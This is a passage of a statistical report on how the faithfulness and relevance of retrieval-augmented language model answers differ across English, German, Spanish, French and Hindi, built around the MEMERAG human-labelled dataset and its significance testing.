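# How the faithfulness and relevance of language models' grounded answers vary across languages

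## What faithfulness and relevance mean, and which languages count as low-resource

A grounded answer is one that a language model is told to write using only the passages supplied with the question. Document search tools, customer-service assistants and many chatbots with web access work this way, but the quality of their answers varies across languages. Researchers have mainly studied faithfulness, which means that the supplied passages support what the answer contains, and relevance, which means that the answer addresses the question. Their results for English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi conflict, most of all for Hindi, which scores higher than English in some studies and much lower in others. The results conflict partly because the studies counted different things and took their questions from different sources.

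Most grounded answers come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, a search component looks through a collection of documents, such as a company's manuals or Wikipedia, and returns the few passages that seem closest to the question. The model receives these passages, called the context, along with the question and writes an answer. Developers like this design because a model's own knowledge goes out of date and has gaps in specialised fields, and because a model tends to invent less when given the right text.

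Both the search and the writing can go wrong. If the search returns useless passages, even a model that sticks closely to them has no useful information for its answer. Researchers usually test the search separately, for instance by counting how many of the relevant passages it finds. The evidence on languages mostly concerns the writing, or what the model does with a fixed set of passages.

### Faithfulness, relevance and factuality

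*MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025), a collection of human-labelled answers in five languages, defines an answer as faithful if the context supports it, "regardless of your world knowledge", and as relevant if it addresses the question, "regardless of the context". An answer is factual if its content is true in the world, whether or not the context supports it. Distinguishing faithfulness from factuality matters because models learn a great deal in training, and this knowledge can contradict the context or go beyond it.

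An invented example shows how the three differ. The question is "When did workers finish the Eiffel Tower?" and the context has two sentences: "Workers finished the Eiffel Tower in 1889. The tower consists of wrought iron."

| Answer sentence | Faithful? | Relevant? | True? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers finished the tower in 1889. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tower consists of wrought iron. | Yes | No | Yes |
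| The tower served as the entrance to that year's World's Fair. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Workers finished the tower in 1899. | No (contradicts the context) | Yes | No |

The sentence about the World's Fair is correct, and many readers would welcome it, but it counts as unfaithful because nothing in the passage supports it. If the passage misprinted the year as 1899, an answer of "1899" would be faithful but false. A faithfulness score therefore measures whether the model kept to its sources, which is what an organisation cares about if it has already checked its documents. The score alone doesn't measure how often users get true answers.

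A sentence can be faithful without copying the passage. "In 1900 the tower was at least ten years old" follows from the date, so it counts as a supported sentence, which is one that a judge finds is stated in the context or follows from it. Relevance also involves judgment. Cruz Blandón and colleagues had annotators label each sentence as directly answering the question, adding context to the answer, or having nothing to do with the question, and treated the first two labels as relevant. An annotator who saw the building material as useful background could well have counted the wrought iron as relevant.

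A model that correctly says the passages don't contain the answer can score well on both faithfulness and relevance, even though the user doesn't get the information. For example, one Hindi question in MEMERAG asks which noble gas doctors use to treat cancer. The model replied that the passages mention no gas for treating cancer, and the annotators marked this sentence as both faithful and directly responsive.

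### Units of counting and judges

The hallucination rate is the share of an output that lacks support, and studies differ on what they take a share of. Take ten answers of four sentences each, with twenty tokens in every sentence (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes). That makes 40 sentences and 800 tokens. Suppose that seven of the answers are clean, two contain one unsupported sentence each, and one contains two. Suppose also that only five tokens in each of those four sentences, a wrong name or date, lack support. The hallucination rate is then:

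- 2.5% by token (20 of 800)
- 10% by sentence (4 of 40)
- 30% by answer (3 of 10)

All three figures describe the same ten answers, so 10% in one study and 30% in another may reflect no difference if the studies use different units.

Comparing languages is also difficult because answer length varies by language, and longer answers have more chances to contain an unsupported sentence. If each sentence independently has a 10% chance of lacking support, a three-sentence answer has a 27% chance of containing at least one that does. In MEMERAG, 250 Spanish answers ran to 563 sentences and 250 Hindi answers to only 351, so a rate per answer would make Spanish look worse even if the sentences were equally well supported. Tokens are not a consistent unit either, because each model splits text differently. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single Tamil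 document came to 42,124 tokens for Google's Gemini and 103,990 for the Chinese model Qwen.

Ideally, studies would judge faithfulness one fact at a time, as Cruz Blandón and colleagues acknowledge, but labelling individual facts costs so much that most studies judge sentences or whole answers instead. This is less precise, since a sentence with three correct details and one invented one usually counts as unsupported.

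Some studies pay native speakers to decide whether each sentence is supported. Others use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to label or score another model's answer, which is far cheaper and allows much larger samples. Researchers check such a judge by comparing its labels with those of human experts, which is called meta-evaluation. Simple accuracy is a poor measure of a judge because most sentences are supported. If 70 of 100 sentences are supported, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time without detecting any unsupported sentences. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones. A judge that approves everything gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing.

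### Native questions and parallel data

Speakers of each language can write their own questions, or researchers can translate one set of questions. This choice affects the results at least as much as the unit of counting does.

MEMERAG takes its native questions from MIRACL, a collection of questions that people wrote independently in their own languages, along with passages from Wikipedia. In the examples that Cruz Blandón and colleagues print, an English speaker asks when Julia Child wrote her book on French cooking, a Spanish speaker asks how Chicago dyes its river green for Saint Patrick's Day, and a Hindi speaker asks about the noble gas. These questions are closer to what a real user might type than translated exam questions are. But their difficulty varies, because looking up a date is easier than explaining a process, and some passages are clearer than others. If a model scores higher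 in Hindi than in English on native questions, it may handle Hindi better, or the Hindi questions may have been easier.

Parallel data remove that doubt by holding the content constant. Liu and colleagues ran tests on Global-MMLU-Lite, a set of multiple-choice questions in 23 languages. They gave the judge the same correct option and the same wrong option in every language version, so a difference between two languages cannot come from the subject matter.

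Translated text tends to have simpler syntax and plainer vocabulary than text that a native speaker writes from scratch, so Cruz Blandón and colleagues argue that translated benchmarks need native ones beside them. Translated content also keeps the outlook of the place it came from. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) looked at fourteen papers that tested models on Indian languages and found that most of the datasets were direct translations from English. It calls this a serious limitation, since a model can do well on such material and badly on tasks that need social and cultural understanding. Some content also loses its meaning in translation. For *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025) translated 541 English instructions into five languages. They had to drop those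 that native speakers found meaningless in scripts without capital letters, such as Hindi's and Arabic's, and kept 371.

Translation errors are probably also uneven across languages. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Translation quality correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of each language's share of web text. They didn't test Hindi, but the pattern suggests that a machine-translated benchmark will contain more mistakes in Hindi than in French, and wrong answers caused by those mistakes will count against the model being tested. Professional translation or checks by native speakers reduce this problem. Careful parallel data are still better for testing whether the language itself makes a model less faithful, but native questions better reflect what users will encounter.

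### Is Hindi a low-resource language?

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for a model to train on, and researchers often use the label when models perform badly in a language. Nobody applies it to English, German, Spanish or French. Whether Hindi is low-resource depends on what one counts.

Hindi counts as low-resource when languages are classified by their number of Wikipedia articles. Kim and colleagues, whose OneRuler benchmark tests models on long documents in 26 languages, require at least 250,000 articles for a high-resource language. Hindi falls short, as do Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil. It would still fall short today, since the Hindi edition had about 172,000 articles in November 2026. Vaidya and colleagues point out how odd this is for a language that ranks third in the world by number of speakers but 62nd by number of Wikipedia articles. Cruz Blandón and colleagues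 also appear to imply that Hindi is low-resource. They describe the five languages in MEMERAG as including both high- and low-resource ones, and Hindi is the only plausible low-resource language among them.

A broader count reverses Kim and colleagues' label for Hindi. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted the world's languages into six classes, from 0 to 5. They used Wikipedia pages to measure raw text and two large catalogues to measure labelled datasets (text annotated for training or testing). The seven languages in class 5 include English, German, Spanish and French. The eighteen in class 4 have comparable amounts of raw text but fewer labelled datasets. Joshi and colleagues name Hindi in a list of languages from these top two classes, and the order of the list suggests that it belongs to class 4. Kim and colleagues cite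 this same paper as a precedent for counting Wikipedia articles.

The disagreement extends to benchmarks. *Global MMLU* (2024), which translates a well-known English exam for language models into 42 languages, treats classes 4 and 5 as high-resource and so labels Hindi "High", as does its smaller offshoot, Global-MMLU-Lite. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) uses another multilingual version of the same exam but puts Hindi in the low-resource group, with Swahili and Yoruba. A Hindi score on much the same questions can therefore count toward the "low-resource" average in one paper and the "high-resource" average in another. *Global MMLU* also departs from its own rule by labelling Korean mid-resource, although Joshi and colleagues give Korean as an example of class 4.

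Hindi is a medium-resource language by its share of web text. That share is usually measured in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages on which many developers train their models. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) sets the threshold for high-resource languages at 1% of Common Crawl and for medium-resource languages at 0.1%. Ojewale and colleagues, who also class Hindi as medium, give it 0.20% of the crawl from early 2025, against 43.37% for English, 4.64% for Spanish and 4.52% for French. Vaidya and colleagues report 0.1967% for Hindi, and *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a dataset of Indian-language web pages, reports 0.2%. In a 2026 crawl, Burkert and colleagues found 41.06% for English, 5.98% for German, 4.66% for Spanish and 4.61% for French. They give no figure for Hindi, but the Spanish and French shares had hardly changed, so Hindi's is probably still about 0.2%.

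Even Hindi's 0.2% share of Common Crawl is uncertain. Burkert and colleagues warn that the automatic language detector behind such shares likely undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. In *www state of multilingualism*, OBDILCI, a group that studies languages on the internet, puts Hindi at 3.77% of all web pages, nearly nineteen times the Common Crawl figure, and at 0.75% on the million most visited sites. Common Crawl is the more useful guide to what a model was trained on, but developers also adjust the mixture of training data. Vaidya and colleagues note that when developers add an Indian language at all, it is Hindi. Meta trained Llama 3.1 to support seven languages besides English, and Hindi was the only Indian one. Such a model was probably trained on more Hindi than a 0.2% share suggests.

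Counting only web text, French has about 23 times as many pages as Hindi, and Hindi has more than 60 times as many as Kinyarwanda, whose share Burkert and colleagues put at 0.003%. An average over a "low-resource" group that includes languages like Kinyarwanda is weak evidence about Hindi.

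## Human judgements of answers in five languages

MEMERAG is the main evidence that language models can be at least as faithful in Hindi as in English. Cruz Blandón and colleagues at Amazon and Tampere University had five models answer questions from supplied passages, then paid native speakers to label every sentence of the answers. The speakers found support in the passages for 73.8% of the Hindi sentences, 71.2% of the German ones and 65.2% of the English ones. The researchers had assumed that English would score highest.

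The models may really have been more faithful in Hindi. But the Hindi questions may also have been easier, the Hindi answers were shorter, and the Hindi annotators may have been more lenient. The published figures allow a partial check of each explanation.

### How the researchers collected and labelled the answers

Native speakers wrote the questions after reading the first 100 words of a randomly chosen Wikipedia article, asking things that the text suggested but didn't answer (Zhang, Thakur and colleagues, 2022, *Making a MIRACL*). A search system then found ten candidate passages for each question, and the native speakers marked which ones were relevant. Zhang and colleagues threw out any question for which the speakers found no relevant passage.

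Cruz Blandón and colleagues first removed questions from this collection whose answers change over time, such as "Who is the president of Spain?", because passages from different years can contradict each other. The model Llama 3 70B flagged 244 of 3,662 English questions and 86 of 1,519 Hindi ones as this type. They then cut the context to five passages per question to reduce the annotators' reading. They chose the five using BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. If none of the top five was relevant, they replaced the lowest-ranked one with a relevant passage. Every model therefore had at least one passage that a native speaker had marked as relevant.

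The five models were Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, a mix of large and small models current in 2024. All received their instructions in English, whatever the language of the question and passages. The instructions were to use only the passages, reply in the language of the question and be concise. To avoid very short answers, Cruz Blandón and colleagues dropped every question that any model answered in fewer than ten words. From the rest they drew 250 answers per language, 50 from each model, which came to 2,322 sentences. No question appears twice in the sample, so the models answered different questions even within one language.

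Getting annotators to agree on faithfulness took several attempts. In a first pilot, three people sorted the sentences of ten English answers into a list of error types and rarely chose the same type. A shorter list brought agreement to only 0.45 on Gwet's AC1, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then designed a flow chart that led annotators through fixed questions to a numbered outcome, and added an option for sentences that were too hard to determine. Agreement rose to 0.81. For the main study, Llama 3 70B also highlighted the parts of the passages that seemed to support each sentence. The English answers took about 25 hours to label, or five and a half minutes per question.

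### Faithfulness by language and by model

Cruz Blandón and colleagues label each model's results with a letter and don't say which model it stands for. The table shows the percentage of sentences that the annotators labelled as supported. The last column, calculated here from their figures, shows the difference between the highest and lowest percentages across the languages.

| Model (number of sentences) | English | German | Spanish | French | Hindi | Range |
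| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-A (615) | 52.7 | 74.3 | 58.6 | 59.6 | 73.2 | 21.6 |
| LLM-B (315) | 76.1 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 58.6 | 84.9 | 29.8 |
| LLM-C (315) | 61.4 | 69.8 | 68.1 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 18.9 |
| LLM-D (743) | 67.3 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 63.0 | 7.5 |
| LLM-E (334) | 77.2 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 59.2 | 73.3 | 18.0 |
| All sentences (2,322) | 65.2 | 71.2 | 65.7 | 62.0 | 73.8 | 11.8 |

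Cruz Blandón and colleagues write that there is "usually a range of 10-20 percentage points" between the languages with the fewest and the most supported sentences, but only LLM-C and LLM-E have gaps of that size. LLM-B's gap is almost 30 points and LLM-D's is under 8. These gaps don't measure a drop from English to other languages. English came first only for LLM-D and LLM-E, while LLM-A and LLM-C did worse in English than in any other language. For LLM-B, French and German were the extremes, with English in between.

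Hindi ranks second or third for all five models, and that consistency puts it first overall. French ranks last for three models and first for LLM-C. Each figure is based on only 50 answers, so some of this variation is surely due to chance.

The overall row gives more weight to models that wrote more sentences. LLM-A and LLM-D, the two least faithful models on average, produced 58% of all the sentences. The order of the languages stays the same if each model counts equally, with Hindi at 74.9%, German at 73.6%, Spanish at 69.1%, English at 66.9% and French at 63.5%.

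Annotators found 3.2% of the English sentences and 0.6% of the Hindi ones too hard to judge, and in the table these count against the model. Leaving them out raises English to 67.4% and Hindi to 74.2%, so Hindi's lead shrinks from 8.6 points to 6.8.

### Relevance

English does much better on relevance. The annotators labelled only 2.2% of the English sentences as unrelated to the question, compared with 12.2% in German and 9.7% in Hindi. Most of the difference comes from one model, as the percentages of unrelated sentences show:

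| Model | English | German | Spanish | French | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-A | 5.8 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| LLM-B | 1.4 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 0 | 8.8 |
| LLM-C | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| LLM-D | 0 | 25.5 | 14.7 | 19.1 | 18.7 |
| LLM-E | 0 | 7.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| All sentences | 2.2 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 9.7 |

LLM-D wrote no unrelated sentences in English, but about a quarter of its German sentences were unrelated. For the other four models, the simple average share of unrelated sentences was 2.2% in English and Spanish, about 1.5% in French, 3.9% in German and 6.4% in Hindi. So without LLM-D, Spanish and French are no worse than English, and German is only slightly worse. The Hindi share is still about three times the English one, mostly because of LLM-A and LLM-B.

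LLM-D was also the wordiest model, with about three sentences per answer, compared with 1.3 for LLM-B and LLM-C. A German example from Cruz Blandón and colleagues suggests how extra sentences can lower a score. Asked to name a well-known university in Pennsylvania, a model wrote "Hier sind einige Beispiele:" ("Here are some examples:"). The annotator labelled this as both unrelated to the question and contradicting the passages. The second label is hard to understand, since the sentence makes no claim that a passage could contradict. Cruz Blandón and colleagues don't say which model wrote it. If LLM-D often introduced lists this way in German, and annotators usually labelled such lines this way, some of its poor German results reflect formatting more than content.

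Relevant sentences also differ in how directly they address the question. In Hindi, 68.9% of all sentences answered it directly, the highest share of the five languages, though Hindi also had more irrelevant sentences than English. Spanish had the lowest share of direct answers, at 48.8%, with another 43.9% of sentences adding context. Cruz Blandón and colleagues attribute this to the Spanish answers being wordier, which seems right, because a longer answer usually adds background to a main point that takes one sentence.

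### Answer length

Hindi and German, the two languages with the most supported sentences, also had the shortest answers, at 24 and 27 words on average. English answers averaged 30 words, French 49 and Spanish 52.

The annotators judged sentences rather than whole answers, so the number of sentences should matter less than how much each one contains. A sentence with more details is more likely to include an unsupported detail. Dividing the word counts by the sentence counts gives about 15 words per sentence in German, 17 in Hindi, 19 in English and 23 in French and Spanish.

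A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose that every word carries the same small risk of introducing something unsupported, in every language. Hindi's 73.8% at 17 words per sentence implies a risk of about 1.8% per word. Applying that risk to the other languages gives the percentages in the third column:

| Language | Words per sentence | Support expected from length alone | Actual support |
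| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 17.0 | (starting point) | 73.8% |
| German | 14.6 | 77% | 71.2% |
| English | 18.9 | 71% | 65.2% |
| French | 22.5 | 67% | 62.0% |
| Spanish | 23.1 | 66% | 65.7% |

Sentence length could account for all of Spanish's gap to Hindi and more than half of French's. It explains much less of English's gap, predicting under 3 points when the actual gap is 8.6. It also predicts that German would do better than Hindi, but German did not. These predictions rest on the crude assumption that every word carries equal risk, and words aren't quite comparable between languages. German joins into one word what English writes as two or three, so German sentences contain more than their word count suggests.

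*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that length matters. In its controlled experiments, a smaller share of what models wrote was true when their responses were longer. The paper attributes this mainly to models running out of facts they have learned well and moving on to ones they have learned less well. It measured factuality, so its result doesn't carry over directly to answers written from passages, but something similar could easily happen there. Once a model has used the two or three relevant sentences in the passages, anything more has to come from elsewhere.

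*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) is more relevant here because it covers faithfulness in retrieval-augmented generation. In its tests, concise answers got higher faithfulness scores than wordy ones, but the wordy ones did better after an adjustment for length. The tests used fewer than 200 English questions per experiment and an LLM judge, so the size of the effect may not hold elsewhere. Still, a difference of a few points between two languages is weak evidence of a difference in faithfulness if one language's answers are twice as long. Cruz Blandón and colleagues did not adjust the percentages of supported sentences for answer length.

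Only some of the differences in length recurred in a second, smaller set of 150 answers per language. Hindi answers were again the shortest, averaging 23 words, and French answers were again long, averaging 48. But German answers were slightly longer than English ones this time, and the Spanish average dropped from 52 words to 39. Hindi answers therefore seem to be consistently short in this setup, while the shortness of German answers in the main set may have been due to chance.

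### Paraphrase, inference and types of error

Annotators also recorded why they considered a sentence supported. In German and Hindi, the most common reason was that the sentence directly paraphrased the passages. They gave this reason for about 41% of all sentences in each language. In English, only 8.5% of sentences were direct paraphrases, and 41.2% were logical conclusions from the passages. Spanish and French fell in between.

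This difference in style might explain why German and Hindi did well, since staying close to a source's wording is safer than drawing conclusions from it. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) offers some evidence for this. It analyses answers by six models to 839 questions in RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the individual words that the source passages didn't support. Models that copied more from the passages had fewer such words. With only six models this is a loose correlation, and the models that copied more may simply have been better.

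French doesn't fit the explanation well. A third of the French sentences were direct paraphrases, more than in Spanish and four times as many as in English, yet French had the least support of all. The Hindi figures are also hard to interpret, because the annotators put 27.4% of Hindi sentences in a category for sentences supported in some "other" way, compared with 0.4% in French. The Hindi annotators probably used this category for sentences that annotators elsewhere would have called paraphrases or conclusions, since the answers themselves are unlikely to have differed so much.

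The unsupported sentences differ even more between languages. The table shows each type of error as a percentage of all sentences:

| Type of error | English | German | Spanish | French | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds new information | 7.0 | 9.6 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 14.8 |
| Contradicts the passages | 4.5 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Wrong reasoning | 10.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
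| Shifts a nuance | 6.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| All other errors | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

By hallucination, most people mean adding new information, and English had the lowest rate of this among the five languages, less than half of Hindi's. New information and contradictions together affected 11.5% of English sentences and between 20.9% and 24.3% of sentences in the other four languages. English falls behind overall only because of wrong reasoning and shifts of nuance, which together affected 16.8% of its sentences and 2.0% of the Hindi ones.

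The claim that the models were more faithful in Hindi is weakened because Hindi's advantage depends on the errors that are hardest to judge. An invented date or a flat contradiction is a clear failure and can do real harm, but careful readers differ on whether a conclusion follows from a passage or whether "often" is a fair rendering of "usually". Based on the same dataset, a product team worried mainly about invented facts has reason to be more careful in Hindi than in English.

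The English pattern may have arisen because the English questions required more inference, which gave the models more opportunities to reason badly. The English annotators may also have been more inclined to see a sentence as an inference and then check whether it held. They described about half of all English sentences as either a logical conclusion or wrong reasoning, while the Hindi annotators did so for 6%. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

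### Differences between the question sets

Zhang and colleagues took the English questions in MIRACL's training and development sets, the two parts that MEMERAG draws on, from an older dataset, TyDi QA, with passages from a February 2019 copy of Wikipedia. Their team wrote the Spanish, French and Hindi questions from scratch in 2022, using Wikipedia as it stood that March. German was one of two "surprise" languages announced later, and the team created its questions in the same way.

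TyDi QA had been public since 2020, so the models may have seen some of the English questions and their answers in training. A model that remembers an answer may write it even if the passages don't include it. The English passages were also three years older than the others, and a model trained on later text might correct or update them. Removing time-dependent questions should have reduced this second problem, but nobody has measured how much either one affected the English results.

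The Wikipedias also differ in size. In MIRACL, the English one had 5.8 million articles, the French one 2.3 million, the Spanish one 1.7 million and the Hindi one only 148,000. Searching a larger encyclopedia turns up more passages that look relevant but aren't, such as those about another person with the same name, so the Hindi models may have been given less misleading material.

Part of the difference in faithfulness between languages may come from the search stage rather than from how well models write in each language. Zhang and colleagues tested how well BM25 ranked the relevant passages in MIRACL, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.458 in Hindi, 0.351 in English, 0.319 in Spanish and 0.183 in French. Hindi also comes first on faithfulness and French last, with English and Spanish almost level in the middle. Cruz Blandón and colleagues used BM25 to pick five of the roughly ten passages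 for each question, so the French models probably got fewer relevant passages than the Hindi ones. This explanation is speculative because it rests on four languages and on searches of the whole encyclopedia, but it can be checked with MIRACL's relevance labels.

The papers don't measure how hard the questions were in each language. Cruz Blandón and colleagues point out that even balancing the questions wouldn't be enough, since the models' answers would still differ in complexity.

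### Differences between the annotators

Of the 250 answers in each language, 240 had a single annotator. Three people labelled each of the other ten so that the researchers could measure agreement. Agreement on whether a sentence was supported was high, with Gwet's AC1 ranging from 0.84 in German to 0.93 in English. But ten answers contain few sentences, so the English figure is based on only 13 sentences and the Hindi figure on 17.

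The second set of answers is a better test, as five people labelled every answer. This table shows their agreement on three kinds of label:

| Language | Supported or not | Exact reason or error type | Relevant or not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.83 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| German | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Spanish | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| French | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

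Cruz Blandón and colleagues consider these results in line with the first set, which is fair for Spanish and Hindi. However, agreement on support fell by about 0.1 in English and German and by 0.17 in French. The drop is probably due in part to a rule change that stopped annotators from marking a sentence as too hard to determine. Agreement is still good enough to trust the broad labels within each language, and annotators were nearly unanimous on relevance.

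The detailed labels are much less reliable. In the first set, agreement on the exact reason or error type was only 0.18 in Hindi and 0.30 in Spanish. Cruz Blandón and colleagues blame ambiguity in the guidelines, and they suspect that some subjectivity would remain however much the guidelines improved. The figures above on paraphrase and error types therefore need some caution. A gap as large as 10.0% against 0.3% for wrong reasoning probably reflects a real difference, but that difference may lie as much in how people label as in what models wrote.

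Agreement within a language also can't show whether annotators in different languages were equally strict, because each language was labelled by a separate group of native speakers. Five Hindi speakers could agree perfectly and all be more lenient than five English speakers. Hindi's lead over English is about one sentence in twelve, so it would disappear if the English annotators had rejected that many sentences that the Hindi annotators would have accepted. This is possible, because more than enough English sentences were marked as having wrong reasoning or shifted nuances to account for the gap.

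The annotator accepted as supported the Hindi reply that the passages mention no gas for treating cancer, but every context was supposed to contain a passage that a native speaker had marked as relevant. At least one of these labels may be wrong, or "relevant" in MIRACL may mean something looser than containing the answer. If models gave this kind of reply more often in Hindi than in other languages, and annotators usually accepted it, that would raise Hindi's faithfulness score. Cruz Blandón and colleagues don't report how often models said that the answer was missing.

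The highlighting could also have affected scores differently across languages. Annotators saw highlights on the passage sentences that Llama 3 70B had picked out as support, and the model may have been better at finding these in English than in Hindi. Missing highlights would tend to make annotators overlook support, so Hindi's true score could be even higher than the reported one. The paper doesn't report how accurate the highlights were, so it is unclear whether this happened.

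Having bilingual annotators judge answers in both of their languages would settle much of the question about strictness. Repeating the study with newer models would also help, because the five models in MEMERAG are at least two years old and two of them are small. No one appears to have done either. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) and *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) reuse the existing labels to test LLM judges, but neither adds human judgements of answers by models from 2025 or 2026.

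An easier check is already possible, because Cruz Blandón and colleagues have released the labels for their second set of answers, including a version that takes the majority view of the five annotators. They published no percentages of supported sentences for it, but anyone can calculate them from the files. Apart from some German ones, the questions are new, so the percentages would show whether Hindi still leads with different questions and majority-vote labels.

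## Whether gaps of ten to twenty points exceed chance

With samples as small as MEMERAG's, chance alone would produce a gap of about 9 to 13 points between a model's best and worst language. Only two of the five models have gaps clearly larger than that. Pooling the models gives better evidence that the languages differ, but most of it comes from Hindi's high score and French's low one, and the evidence for a difference between Hindi and English is much weaker. Cruz Blandón and colleagues didn't test whether the differences between languages were significant. The calculations below are original and use only their published percentages and sentence counts.

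### The error in a single percentage

LLM-B and LLM-C each wrote 315 sentences, or 63 per language. Suppose annotators found support for 70% of one model's 63 sentences in one language. Another 63 such sentences would give a different percentage, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a share p of n independent sentences, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), the formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for scores that are either right or wrong. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 63), or 5.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the model's true rate in that language could plausibly be from 59% to 81%.

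Even that interval is slightly too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated small tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, this method's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 70% of 63 sentences runs from 58% to 80%. The correction is small here, and other problems with the data matter more.

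### The gap between the best and worst of five languages

If a model were equally faithful in all five languages, its measured scores would still differ by chance. The gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to be larger than the gap between two languages chosen in advance, because we pick the extremes after seeing the results. It also grows with the number of languages. University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* gives its average size as 1.13 standard errors for two groups, 2.33 for five and 3.08 for ten. With a standard error of 5.8 points, the highest and lowest of five scores would be 13 points apart on average, even if the model were equally faithful in every language.

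Chance is an unlikely explanation only when a gap is well above this average. According to the University of Washington's *Critical values for the Studentized range*, the gap between the highest and lowest of five equal groups exceeds 3.86 standard errors one time in twenty, compared with 2.77 for two groups.

The next table applies both figures to each model. The standard errors use the model's average rate of support and one fifth of its total number of sentences. All figures except the sentence counts are percentages or percentage points.

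| Model | Sentences per language | Average support | Standard error | Average gap from chance | One-in-twenty threshold | Observed gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-A | 123 | 62.8 | 4.4 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 21.6 |
| LLM-B | 63 | 79.7 | 5.1 | 11.8 | 19.6 | 29.8 |
| LLM-C | 63 | 72.1 | 5.7 | 13.1 | 21.8 | 18.9 |
| LLM-D | 149 | 61.9 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 15.4 | 7.5 |
| LLM-E | 67 | 70.1 | 5.6 | 13.0 | 21.6 | 18.0 |

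Only LLM-A and LLM-B pass the threshold. LLM-C and LLM-E have gaps of 18 or 19 points, which would be only moderately unusual if the models performed equally well in every language. LLM-D's gap is slightly smaller than chance would produce on average.

When five models are tested, there is about a 23% probability that at least one would pass even if none had real differences between languages. A stricter threshold of 4.60 standard errors, which would be exceeded by chance one time in a hundred, corrects for this. LLM-A and LLM-B still pass, with gaps of 20.1 and 23.3 points.

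LLM-B's gap is mostly about French, since the spread among its other four languages is within the range of chance.

The other three models may still have been more faithful in some languages than in others. If a model's true rates in two languages were 10 points apart, a comparison of 63 sentences in each language would find a significant difference less than a quarter of the time.

### All five models together

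Pooling the models gives between 351 and 563 sentences per language. Annotators found support for 1,558 of the 2,322 sentences, or 67.1%. At that rate, Hindi would have about 236 supported sentences and French about 362, but Hindi had 259 and French had 335.

A chi-square test combines such discrepancies into one number. For each language, it squares the difference between the actual and expected number of supported sentences and divides by the expected number. It does the same for the unsupported sentences, then adds up the results. With five languages, the test has four degrees of freedom, because once the overall rate is fixed, only four of the languages' rates can vary freely. If all five languages had the same underlying rate, the total would average 4 and would exceed 9.5 one time in twenty.

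For MEMERAG, the chi-square statistic is 18.0. A value at least this large would occur by chance about once in 800 tries (p = 0.001). Hindi contributes 7.1 of the total, French 6.3 and German 3.5. English and Spanish, which are close to the overall average, contribute about 0.5 each.

The test shows that the five languages are unlikely to be all equal, but not which ones differ. Of the ten pairs, only Hindi–French and German–French pass a threshold corrected for ten comparisons. Hindi leads English by 8.6 points, but the gap would have to exceed 9.4 points to pass.

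That threshold may be too strict for Hindi and English, since the researchers expected English to come first and were interested in this comparison from the start. If it is treated as a single planned comparison, the 95% interval for Hindi's lead is about 2 to 15 points. The data therefore favour Hindi, but the true lead could be too small to matter.

Pooling the models can also hide differences between languages, because opposite results partly cancel out. French, for example, was LLM-C's best language but the worst for three other models. Running the chi-square test separately for each model and adding the statistics gives a total of 57 with 20 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a total above 31 one time in twenty. Individual models therefore probably vary by language, but they don't share one ranking of languages.

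### Sentences from the same answer

All these calculations treat each sentence as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Two sentences in one answer share a question, a set of passages and usually an annotator. If the passages are confusing and the first sentence contains an error, the second is more likely to contain one too.

The standard correction divides the number of sentences by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sentences per answer and ρ is the correlation between the labels of sentences in the same answer. ρ is 0 when the labels are unrelated and 1 when sentences in the same answer always get the same label. The division gives the number of independent sentences that would be equally informative.

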